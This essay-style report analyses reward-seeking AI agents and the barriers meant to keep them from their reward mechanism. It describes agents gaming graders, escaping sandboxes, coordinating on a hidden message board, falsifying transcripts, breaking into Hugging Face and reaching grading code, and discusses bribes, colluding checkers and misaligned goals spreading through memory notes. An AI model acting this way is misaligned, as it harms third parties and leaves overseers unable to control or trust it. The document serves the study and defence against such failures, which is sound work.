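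Longer tasks give an agent more time to look for a flaw. At the 2 percent chance per hour used earlier, an agent that works for 27 hours has a 42 percent chance of getting past the barrier, even if it is no better at finding flaws than before. A more capable agent may also find more flaws per hour. The time horizon doesn't directly measure either risk, because it compares tasks by how long they take people, and a model may finish much sooner.

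AI agents also help build the systems that train them. Cotra pointed out in 2022 that a model able to automate machine-learning research would have to be good at writing automated reward signals and the software that human evaluators use. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and faster research doesn't show how often a model works on its own grader.

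For some jobs, the reward mechanism extends into the outside world. If an agent runs an online shop and its reward is the monthly profit, the mechanism includes the customers, the payment system and the accounts. Developers can lock the accounts, but they can't put the customers out of reach, because the agent has to deal with them to run the shop.

Developers still have alternatives. They can let an agent write calendar tests for a different model and have people review the tests before anyone uses them. They can train a shop-running agent on simulated shops, then put it to work in a real one without further training, so that real profit is never used as a reward. These arrangements take more time, and the agent learns less from real results. Companies will therefore be under pressure to lower their barriers, and competition will make that pressure harder to resist, but the argument from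 usefulness doesn't show that they have to give in.

### A small chance, repeated

Companies run agents an enormous number of times, so even a very unlikely breach may happen eventually. If each episode has an independent probability p of a breach, the probability of at least one in n episodes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an agent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of gaining access to the reward mechanism in each episode, the chance that it does so at least once is about 63 percent over a million episodes and more than 99.99 percent over ten million. To keep that chance at 1 percent over a million episodes, the chance per episode would have to be about one in a hundred million.

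The formula assumes that episodes are independent and that p never changes, and neither is quite true. If "one in a million" means the chance that the barrier has a flaw that every episode could exploit, running it a million times leaves the chance at one in a million. More realistically, an agent has to try, and people may notice. Suppose a barrier has a flaw, each attempt to use it succeeds 1 percent of the time, and developers notice half of the failed attempts and repair the flaw as soon as they notice one. With success probability a and detection probability d, the chance that a success comes first is

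a / (a + (1 − a)d),

or about 2 percent, however many episodes the company runs. If developers notice only one failed attempt in twenty, it rises to about 17 percent.

So detection can defeat the argument from scale for any single flaw. But software keeps changing, and each change can introduce another flaw. After fifty flaws like this one, each with a 2 percent chance of a breach before it is repaired, the chance of at least one breach is back to 63 percent.

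Episodes also stop being independent when agents can learn from one another. Vaid's agents mostly copied cheats they saw a teammate get away with. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, saw the earlier code of six neighbours, and had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the test. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest 2 percent. Where the honest agents stayed silent, 30 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds.

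Rejecting cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. One explanation is that even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to cheat. Within a single conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem: 70 percent did, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

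*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on small open models, having learned to cheat, passed the behaviour to more powerful commercial models through code and shared memory. A company could therefore guard its best model carefully and still expose it to a method of cheating that a weaker model had found.

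Warnings travel through the same channels. In Vaid's networks, cheating after three rounds was 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30 percent when they didn't. Timing mattered a lot in smaller teams, where 20 percent of warned agents copied an unlabeled cheat but 82 percent copied one the system had already accepted. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and issuing warnings before it is accepted.

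These experiments tested gaming, mostly through code written to satisfy one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They don't show that a method for getting past a barrier would spread as easily. Even the gaming didn't always spread, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Developers can also give agents separate sandboxes with no shared memory, although supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI managed to communicate in July 2026.

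### What favours the defenders

A more capable model can help guard a reward mechanism as well as attack it. Developers can use one to search the barrier for flaws before they train an agent behind it. They have advantages that a confined agent lacks, including the source code, the activity logs, as much time as they want and the ability to fix what they find. But they have to find every flaw that matters, because the agent needs only one to get through.

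The guard could still work even if it is itself a reward-seeking agent. Mallen points out that a reward-seeking monitor has no straightforward reason to collude with the agent it watches, because it cares only about its own reward. If developers reward it for accurate reports, it should report accurately. This assumes that the developers can tell which reports are accurate. Redwood Research also expects such controls to become unreliable at the capability levels where fitness-seekers are most likely to take over.

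Defenders can also use several layers of protection. If an agent has to get past four independent layers, and each stops it 90 percent of the time, its chance of getting through is 1 in 10,000. But layers often share parts. If there is also a 1 percent chance that one flaw defeats all four, the agent's overall chance is a little over 1 percent, about a hundred times higher. A fifth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, so it would be better to find out what the layers have in common.

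Noticing an attempt helps only if it happens in time. Cohen thinks that having a person approve each action would add almost no protection against a very advanced agent, because any plan to gain power would already have to look harmless. The evidence is more encouraging for less advanced agents. Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat, though the cheats were simple. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into another company's platform before anyone stopped them.

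The disagreement therefore depends largely on how far the agent's ability exceeds that of its guards. Cohen, Cotra and Mallen are thinking of agents that would outmatch every person and trusted model protecting the mechanism, in which case the defenders' advantages may not help much. While the agent and its guards are closer in ability, whether the agent gains access depends on how carefully developers build, monitor and repair the barrier.

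### A weakness in cryptography

Cryptography is one component that many layers of protection share. Hardware enclaves depend on digital signatures, and a rule that two people must approve each change to the grader can depend on them too. An agent that could forge signatures might get past both at once.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it affected algorithms now in use (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, December 2026).

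This supports part of the case for inevitability. Better models revealed a weakness in something engineers had trusted, and two companies found such weaknesses separately, so others with comparable models may be able to find them too. A mathematical flaw is also harder to fix than a programming mistake, because every system that uses the algorithm may have to replace it.

The statement does not show that an agent can now get past a barrier. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the signatures used in enclaves or approval systems are affected. Turning a mathematical weakness into a practical attack may also take much more work. Both companies and the British agency said they saw no immediate threat, and the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard.

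The defenders also learned of the problem first. The companies told the US government before the public, and they say the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than before. Until then, any part of their barriers that uses the weakened algorithms will stay secure only if nobody, including their own agents, turns the discovery into a working attack.

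## What happened when AI agents went after a scorer they could not reach?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI spent several days trying to fool a grader that they could neither see nor change. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another, and the grader was outside the sandboxes. The agents pursued a high score even though this was an evaluation, so the score would not have changed the models.

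Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour from inside OpenAI. METR published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

### From the sandboxes to Hugging Face

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, using several models. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release, did most of the damage. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

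Many of the agents had a task that was unintentionally impossible, because the weakness in their instructions didn't offer a way in. While looking for a way to cheat, some of them noticed signs of other agents in a shared internal service, and on 8 July one of them began leaving messages there. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Agents also got out of their sandboxes and onto the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, took control of some of its servers and copied private data.

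About 700 agents joined that attack. Of the 533 active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent soon took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks.

### A check that did not exist

METR found that within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on every task by calculating the flag instead of capturing it. Submitting the calculated flag would have been enough, because OpenAI's grader only checked whether the flag was correct.

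The agents believed otherwise. Some had read the paper on ExploitGym, which describes a further check on whether the agent used the specified weakness. They concluded that a model would review the record of their work, trace where the flag had come from and disqualify them. They called an agent "poisoned" if its record already contained the calculated flag, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

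The agents therefore wanted to stage a break-in that looked genuine and remove the evidence that they had already seen the answer. One agent took charge of the work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. The lead agent pursued three approaches, and the table gives METR's account of how far the agents got by 13 July.

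| Approach | What the agents achieved | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the target program for an easier one | Easier versions of many targets | A way to make their tasks use them |
| Falsify the record of their work | Small falsifications in some transcripts | A way to remove evidence already recorded |
| Tamper with the grading itself | Some information about what happens after an agent submits its work | A general way to fool or change the grader |

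The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. According to METR, the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might reveal how the grader worked. OpenAI's technical report gives a simpler motive, that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because most of the agents already had the correct flag and so had little use for solutions. OpenAI's shorter article, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports this and adds that some agents went on attacking Hugging Face days after finding the flag.

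OpenAI calls the episode a "failed metagame" because all this work did nothing to improve the agents' scores. That failure had little to do with the barrier. The grader was open to a much simpler cheat the whole time, and the agents tried more only because they mistakenly believed they needed to. The barrier kept them from learning how the grader worked, but this also left their mistake uncorrected and gave them a reason to search for information elsewhere. Much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation.

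A barrier around the scorer is meant to make honest work a reward-seeking agent's best option. Here, many agents had no honest work to do, and some of the machines outside the barrier belonged to other people.

### What failed

Isolation failed to keep the agents from reaching each other, the internet, or OpenAI's own systems. It had also failed before July, and people at OpenAI had noticed.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes this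 history as a failure to act on several warning signs.

After the July discovery, OpenAI's engineers closed the routes they knew about, brought a rebuilt service online early on 6 July and let the evaluations resume the next day. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. The calculation about repeated attempts in the previous section assumed that developers repair a flaw as soon as they notice someone using it. Here, they took weeks to respond to the early signs, and the agents found another flaw less than two days after the rebuild.

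Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July.

### What held, and for how long

OpenAI reports that agents tried to erase or falsify the record of what they had done, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

METR found that agents had successfully falsified some part of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. This finding and OpenAI's statement can both be true if the graders read a different record from the transcripts METR examined. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI's statement also covers only the attempts OpenAI observed, and successful falsifications would be the hardest to observe.

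On 19 July, agents got much closer to the reward mechanism. Some of them ran on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's later Astra, and used material left behind by earlier agents. According to OpenAI's August report, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of research machines and took over parts of a running evaluation that other agents were connecting to. In a later, more specific account, quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI said that five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

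This later account doesn't contradict what OpenAI said in August about its logs. OpenAI was discussing the models behind the Hugging Face attack, and its statement was about attempts to falsify the record of an agent's actions. An agent can change an evaluation's settings or read its grading code without altering that record. The statement is therefore not evidence that the whole reward mechanism stayed out of reach. The settings and grading code are part of that mechanism, so by 19 July the barrier around it had failed as well. The August report does not mention any agent changing a recorded score.

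The response that day was also too slow to prevent the takeover. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. All the agent actions that OpenAI's chronology lists for that day happened between those two times. At 17:34, an agent completed an evaluation challenge in the intended way.

Fast Company Middle East reported that, according to an OpenAI researcher, the captured machines did not have access to the models' weights. If that is right, the agents reached the grading code but not the part of the system where the reward changes the model.

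### Impossible tasks and long runs

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The chance that a given task came up was therefore about 47 times as high for an unsolved task as for one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This agrees with the threshold calculation, in which tampering is most attractive on impossible tasks. The agents often concluded that their task was impossible, though a task that no model has solved isn't necessarily impossible.

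Agents were also more likely to probe their sandbox and find the message board the longer they worked. A longer run gives an agent more chances to notice an opening and more time to exhaust the legitimate approaches it can think of. OpenAI allowed some agents far more reasoning than customers get, to measure the most its models could do.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the internal model's training and found that the model had earned rewards for similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. After briefly considering whether this would be allowed, it found a way into the environment that held the original, copied the library and received a high reward.

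In another task, the instructions required a social media post to show a particular time, but the interface offered no way to set one. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time and got its reward. This satisfied the instructions, so a task-seeking agent with no respect for limits might have done the same.

OpenAI found that this out-of-bounds probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Some of the training took place while an earlier message board and an unintended route to the internet were open.

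Turner's argument is reassuring only about behaviour that training never rewarded. In OpenAI's training, some behaviour got past the barriers, and training strengthened it. To rely on Turner's argument, a developer needs barriers that hold during training and has to fix training tasks that an agent can complete only by going out of bounds.

### Production settings

OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its models from doing dangerous hacking so that it could measure their full ability. It also ran the evaluation without the instructions it gives its commercial models and without the second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but did not run them on this evaluation. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached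 Hugging Face.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. When the model ran in OpenAI's production software with the production instructions, this tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. These are preliminary results from one test, but a reduction of that size suggests much of the behaviour depended on the setting.

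A 100-fold drop in each agent's tendency to attack does not necessarily make an attack 100 times less likely. One agent started the main message board, and one found the login details that made it possible to get into Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, nearly every agent that came across it joined. With tens of thousands of agents running, even a small share could be enough to start a similar attack.

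Production settings are also hard to use in tests of how well a model can hack, which need them most. The company has a reason to remove the model's restraints before giving it a series of break-ins to attempt, so these tests require the strongest containment.

### What were the agents after?

Much of the evidence suggests reward-seeking. The agents reasoned at length about how the grader would judge them and organised their work around that judgement. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases METR examined, their stated aim was always to fool the automated grader, never people. A task-seeking agent would gain nothing from a record of a break-in that never happened.

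The agents' false belief about the grader is useful evidence because their behaviour followed what they thought the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues had used their grader gap to look for the same kind of dependence under controlled conditions.

But some of these agents sacrificed their own reward for others, which an agent interested only in its own reward should not do. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Several crashed or ended their own runs this way. Some agents recruited others that had little time left on their tasks, pressing them to take part.

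The recruiters told poisoned agents that they had no score left to lose. If an agent believed that, it risked nothing by helping, and even a slight inclination to cooperate would have been enough. Indifference to its own score would not give an agent a reason to help, but METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers and also expected the board's research into cheating to be widely useful.

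OpenAI trains models to work in teams on some tasks, using an official communication tool, and thinks the habit carried over to settings without the tool. The agents also readily deferred to one another. In one case, an agent paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued.

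OpenAI quotes some agents that read the board, called the activity unethical and declined to take part. Another rejected a proposal to email the owner of a dataset and ask for access, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Most of the agents on the board came from two models, so agents with the same training could evidently make quite different choices.

No single motive explains all of this behavior. Concern with the grader explains the forged records and the interest in how scoring worked, but habits of teamwork and persistence better explain the sacrifices and why agents kept going after their own tasks were lost.

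The cooperation also weakens Mallen's reassurance that reward-seeking agents generally share no common goal. In July, hundreds of agents with different tasks worked together because they could all benefit from one general way of fooling the grader. The incident does not show whether they would have helped the group if doing so had clearly meant losing a reward they still expected to win.

### Anthropic's models and real systems

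Anthropic's Claude models also broke into real systems in 2026, but apparently for a different reason. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four such cases, all during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned, described it as reckless pursuit of the task, and found no attempt at concealment.

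Unlike OpenAI's agents, which worked hard to look as though they had completed their tasks, these Claude models were trying to complete theirs. Reward-seeking could still have contributed, since completing the task was presumably also the way to a good score, but the behavior Anthropic describes can be explained without it. An agent that cares only about its assigned task can still damage other people's systems if it thinks the task calls for it and ignores signs that the damage is real. A sandbox with no route to the internet would have prevented these four break-ins, but moving the grader further out of reach would not have.

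### The limits of the investigation

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The earlier incidents in training and the events of 19 July were out of scope. OpenAI's account is therefore the main source on the closest the agents came to reward tampering.

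METR acknowledges other weaknesses. Because there were about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their data also missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. They studied only the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the message board, at most around 6 percent of the tens of thousands in total, so they can't say how the rest would have behaved if they had found it.

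OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges a conflict that any such investigator faces, because a harsh report might discourage companies from allowing the next investigation. It says this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

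OpenAI's technical report is harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the report contains essentially none of the models' own reasoning. The company's shorter article quotes some, but readers still depend on OpenAI's choice of examples.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July and restricted access to its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. In late August, OpenAI was still holding off on its largest planned training run while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs.

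Most of the security changes aim to keep a single flaw from exposing the whole system. High-risk code must now run in more strongly isolated sandboxes, and the sandbox and the wider cluster have independent network controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach, and is using its own models to search for weaknesses. Independent layers would have helped in July, when agents used one shared service both to exchange messages and to escape.

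On 19 July, more than five hours passed before anyone began stopping the evaluation. OpenAI's monitoring rules address that delay. They now require automated monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

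OpenAI is also changing what it rewards. More of its graders now assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished, and they give credit for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent facing an impossible task can then earn some reward honestly, so a reward-seeking agent has less reason to tamper. This depends on the grader distinguishing broken tasks from difficult ones, because otherwise agents could earn easy credit by giving up on difficult tasks.

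The monitoring depends on agents continuing to write down what they are doing. In July they did so very openly, and METR found little sign that they wanted to disguise their reasoning, although one agent wondered whether anyone was recording it. If training ever penalised agents for what they write in their reasoning, a reward-seeking agent could learn to leave its plans out.

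## Can the two kinds of agent diverge while the mechanism stays secure?

Suppose a developer builds a barrier around the reward mechanism that no agent can get past, and sells the coding agent to customers. One customer runs a booking website whose calendar gives the wrong weekday for 29 February. The job won't produce a reward because the customer has no hidden tests. A task-seeking agent fixes the calendar anyway because that is the task, but a reward-seeking agent has no such reason to fix it, and the barrier can't give it one.

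Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares a partly reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog. The dog will work for food if the trainer can see it and is its best source of food. It is much less inclined to help when it is out of sight or has found spilled food. Putting a barrier around the reward mechanism is like locking the trainer's cupboard, but the AI may still be unobserved, and someone else may be able to offer it rewards.

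### Work that nobody grades

Developers usually finish training a model before they release it, so most of its work for customers earns no reward. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks it is quite unclear what a reward-seeking agent would do when there is no reward to earn, and considers several possibilities.

The agent may act as if it were still in training. No matter how strong the evidence that the customer is real, it imagines the most likely way the job could be a training task and works for the reward that would follow. This makes sense for an agent that cares only about reward. If g is its estimate of the chance that someone will grade the job, g multiplies the expected reward of every option equally, so g doesn't affect which option is best unless it is exactly zero.

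Such an agent repairs the calendar, but only as thoroughly as it expects a grader to check. It may get every weekday right and leave a fault in a part of the website that no grader looked at in training. Mallen calls this "Potemkin work", after the sham villages with impressive fronts. A customer will soon notice a wrong weekday, so Mallen worries more about jobs such as AI safety research, where people may not notice bad work for years.

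The agent might also fall back on its other motives as it becomes more confident that nobody is grading. Suppose a thorough repair would raise its expected reward by 0.5 if someone graded the job, but the agent values finishing early as much as 0.05 of reward. It does the thorough repair only if 0.5g is more than 0.05, where g is the probability it assigns to being graded, so g must be above 10 percent. The other motives could also be good. In an earlier essay for Redwood Research, Mallen suggests that an agent with some real wish to help might do better work once it stopped worrying about its grade.

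Training should favour agents that always act as if someone is grading, because an agent that slackens when it thinks no one is grading will sometimes do so on a training task and lose reward. But this pressure could be weak if no training task looked as real as the customer's website, because training would then never have penalised the agent for slackening when it was this confident that no one was grading.

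The agent might also reconsider what it wants. "Get a high reward" was a workable aim throughout training, but it would no longer guide the agent's actions if the agent saw strong evidence that no reward exists. Mallen expects an intelligent agent to notice how much depends on what it wants and to think about it, with unpredictable results. The agent would have much more occasion to do this during months of work on the developer's own systems than during a short calendar repair.

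*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) provides some evidence for the fallback. Che and Wu trained models on harmless tasks unrelated to safety, in an artificial environment that displayed a payoff, such as an account balance. Afterwards, the models abandoned a safe action when a dashboard showed a payoff for an unsafe one, though they otherwise always took the safe action. When the researchers hid the dashboard, the models went back to the safe action, so in this case the behaviour they fell back on was good. However, a model that can't see a score may still believe that someone is keeping one.

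Developers could grade some of the customers' jobs and keep training the agent on the results. This would give a reward-seeking agent a clear aim again, and Mallen expects it would make the agent's motives less likely to drift. If the developers chose jobs at random and the agent couldn't tell which ones would be graded, grading slightly more than one in ten would be enough for the agent that prefers to finish early.

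But the customer has no hidden tests for grading the agent's work. If the reward comes from the customer's rating instead, the customer becomes part of the reward mechanism, and the barrier is no longer perfect because the agent can flatter or mislead them. Training against the faults that people notice may also leave the agent with faults they don't notice. Mallen adds that if the reward measures how well a whole deployment is going, the agent may treat all its jobs as one episode. Its separate runs would then have a reason to cooperate against the developers, a reason they lack when each run has its own reward.

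### Reward from someone else

Now suppose an outsider leaves a file in the customer's project, promising the agent a high reward for adding a back door to the booking system. The barrier stops the outsider from changing the developer's reward, but it doesn't stop the outsider from making this promise.

The outsider could offer something that the agent treats as a reward, such as a score on a screen. Che and Wu's models pursued a displayed payoff at the expense of the actual task, even in subject areas outside their training, and followed the payoff wherever the researchers moved it. Models that had never seen the payoff in training stayed honest. A developer can therefore secure the real reward and still have an agent that follows a number somebody else controls. The experiment used a visible payoff, though, and a promised one may be less effective.

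The outsider could also promise to deliver real reward later, once it has control of the model and the records of its work. Mallen points out that this would take almost no resources. Anyone who can supply a high number can satisfy an agent that wants only that, as easily as its developers can.

Suppose the agent thinks honest work would earn a reward of 1 with probability s if someone graded it. Its expected reward for honest work is then gs. If a grader would reject the back door, and the agent thinks the outsider will pay a reward of 1 with probability m, it adds the back door when

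m > gs.

If s = 0.7 and grading is certain, m has to be above 0.7. If the agent puts the chance of grading at 5 percent, m only has to be above 0.035. If no grader would notice the back door, the agent gives up nothing by adding it, so any m above zero is enough. The task-seeking agent doesn't accept at any value of m, because the reward wouldn't fix the calendar. An outsider could still trick it into believing the customer had asked for the back door.

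The formula assumes that the agent values later reward as much as reward for the current job, which is doubtful. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation study based on the July incident, cites an experiment on reward-seeking models that found no evidence that they cared about reward beyond the episode. An agent that ignores later reward would ignore the promise, unless it thought the outsider could reopen the episode and change its reward.

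Another AI could make the offer. Suppose the developer has a second copy of the model check the first copy's repairs for back doors. The checker normally reports what it finds, because it cares only about its own reward. But the first copy could promise to reward the checker for staying silent. Mallen thinks the checker might believe this if AI systems looked capable of taking control, because keeping the promise would take so few resources.

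Mallen goes further and suggests that nobody may need to make the agent an offer. An agent might reason that whoever holds power in the future will reward the AI systems that helped them get it, and start helping in advance. Mallen calls this plausible but quite uncertain. The agent would have to care about distant reward, guess who will hold power and what help they would have wanted, and expect them to reward it.

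Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard problem in decision theory, gives a reason to doubt that the coding agent would be paid. A traveller stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a ride once they reach town. In town, the traveller has no further reason to pay, so a driver who foresees this leaves the traveller in the desert. Likewise, a party that has already gained power no longer needs the coding agent's help. Mallen, discussing how selfish agents might cooperate, replies that payment would require so little that even a slight inclination to honour such bargains would be enough to motivate it.

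A future power could also run many simulations of the calendar job and reward the simulated agents for adding the back door. An agent that couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation might then add the back door in the real job too. None of the experiments described here shows a model acting on incentives this remote.

### Teaching an agent to ignore outside offers

Mallen proposes training agents to respond only to their developers' incentives. In one version, developers train several copies of a model in situations that look identical, but each copy's reward function is designed by different people. The developers then release only the copy that learned from their own reward function. Developers could also offer the agent fake bribes and train it to refuse them.

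This training has the same weakness as other training against visible misbehaviour. The agent may learn to refuse only offers that look like tests, and a real offer may look different from any that the developers invented. The agent also has to believe that the developers ran the training as they described it.

The developers can make some promises harder to keep by deleting the checker's transcripts. Nobody could then retrain the model on them with a higher reward, although a determined party might find another way to reward it. Deletion also removes evidence about what went wrong, but Mallen thinks developers could recover much of it by running the checker again on the same repair.

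Developers might instead persuade the agent that they will stay in control, so that it puts m close to zero. If this isn't true, the agent would hold a false belief, which could make its advice on other matters worse. Mallen would mostly limit this to checkers.

### How a motive could change and spread

The agent's motive might change during use, as well as its circumstances. If one run of the coding agent acquires a longer-term goal, it could pass that goal to later runs through memory files, messages or code comments.

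Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* explains why longer-term goals are the ones likely to spread. An agent that only wants a reward for today's repair gains nothing by influencing tomorrow's run, but an agent that wants something like permanent administrator access to the booking system does, because later runs can continue the work. Even if such goals are rare at first, they are the ones that agents have a reason to write down.

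The first such run could be a fluke, or it could come from an unusually ambitious task or an agent that hides a mistake and then has to cover up the fact that it hid it. If one run in 100,000 leaves such a note, a million runs produce about ten notes. If 1,000 later runs read and follow each note, the goal affects about 10,000 runs, or one in a hundred. A test of 10,000 separate runs before release would probably not have produced any notes.

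In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes can carry a goal in this way. They gave an agent instructions that made it misaligned, in a situation where it couldn't act on its goal. They then started a second agent with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, in a situation where acting on that goal was possible. Only the first agent's memory carried over.

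In one of the 20 scenarios, the first agent aimed to delete a folder of team documents that it had classed as a security risk. The folder wasn't in its copy of the project, and it had no permission to delete anything, so it left a note. The second agent's task was to save some changes to the project. It read the note, found the folder and deleted the team's only copy.

Across ten models, the second agent carried out the misaligned action in 58 percent of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal explicitly. Some of those instructions also suggested carrying the goal into later sessions. The rate was 18 percent when the instructions described only what the agent valued, and zero without the misaligned instructions.

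The notes could remain effective for a long time. Das and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and scenario, running up to 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent's session and the second's. In eight combinations, these sessions added many other notes, and in five of those eight the second agent still acted on the original note almost as often as it ever had. In another combination, an agent in one of the sessions recognised the note as malicious and added a warning, and the behaviour stopped. Weaker models could also influence stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to copy a model to an outside machine in one of eight runs after reading its own note about doing so, and in five of eight after reading a note from the smaller GPT-5 Mini.

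The second agent had no misaligned instructions and followed the note because it trusted its memory, so a task-seeking agent could do this too. Mallen still considers reward-seeking and similar agents especially vulnerable, partly because their original aim may stop making sense once they are at work.

Das and colleagues deliberately searched for instructions that caused misalignment, so their rates don't show how often it would happen naturally. They also cite reports of similar behaviour in other models. In safety tests that gave it a strong goal, an early version of Claude Opus 4 left hidden notes for future copies of itself. OpenAI models wrote unauthorised instructions, including some to conceal mistakes, into the summaries they use to continue long jobs. Redwood Research called this kind of spread speculative in 2025. These cases make it less speculative, but they fall far short of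 a lasting change of motive across a company's agents.

Das and colleagues describe earlier work on "mind viruses", goals that spread when one agent persuades another to adopt them. In that work, a brief warning in the instructions gave nearly complete protection. They expect spread through notes in memory to be harder to stop, because an agent treats the notes as its own records.

### Limiting communication and auditing during use

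The developer can give the coding agent a separate memory for each customer, delete the memory periodically, or provide none. Das and colleagues tested removing the memory tool on 156 combinations of model and scenario, and the share of runs in which the goal spread fell from 71 percent to 11 percent. The first agents still wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74 percent of sessions, but the second agents often didn't find it. A coding agent has to leave files behind because the customer pays for them. Without a memory, it also has to work out how the booking website is structured each time.

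Another model can check notes before the agent stores them. In the same combinations, this check reduced the spread from 71 to 34 percent. The check worked much less well on subtler goals, because a note like "always round up the success rate in reports" can look like an ordinary office rule.

Das and colleagues suggest also checking whether the current task justifies each action. Such a check could have saved the team's documents, since saving changes to a project doesn't require deleting a folder. It would help less when a harmful action resembles normal work. For example, fixing a calendar sometimes requires deleting an outdated test.

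Redwood Research recommends repeating safety audits while the agent is in use, since an audit before release can't reproduce months of accumulated notes. Developers can reset the agent to its original state, which is a big advantage. They can also use a fresh copy without the memory to look for problems. It won't have picked up a goal from the notes, but it may lack the context to recognise a bad action. A copy that has read the notes has the context, but may agree with the goal and not report it. Audits also take staff away from testing the next model.

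To test these measures, Mallen proposes having a team of testers control a small, random share of the agent's runs and try to cause a failure in the others. If the testers control one run in a thousand and still get a back door into a booking website that a different run repaired, the developers need tighter limits on what their agents can pass to each other.

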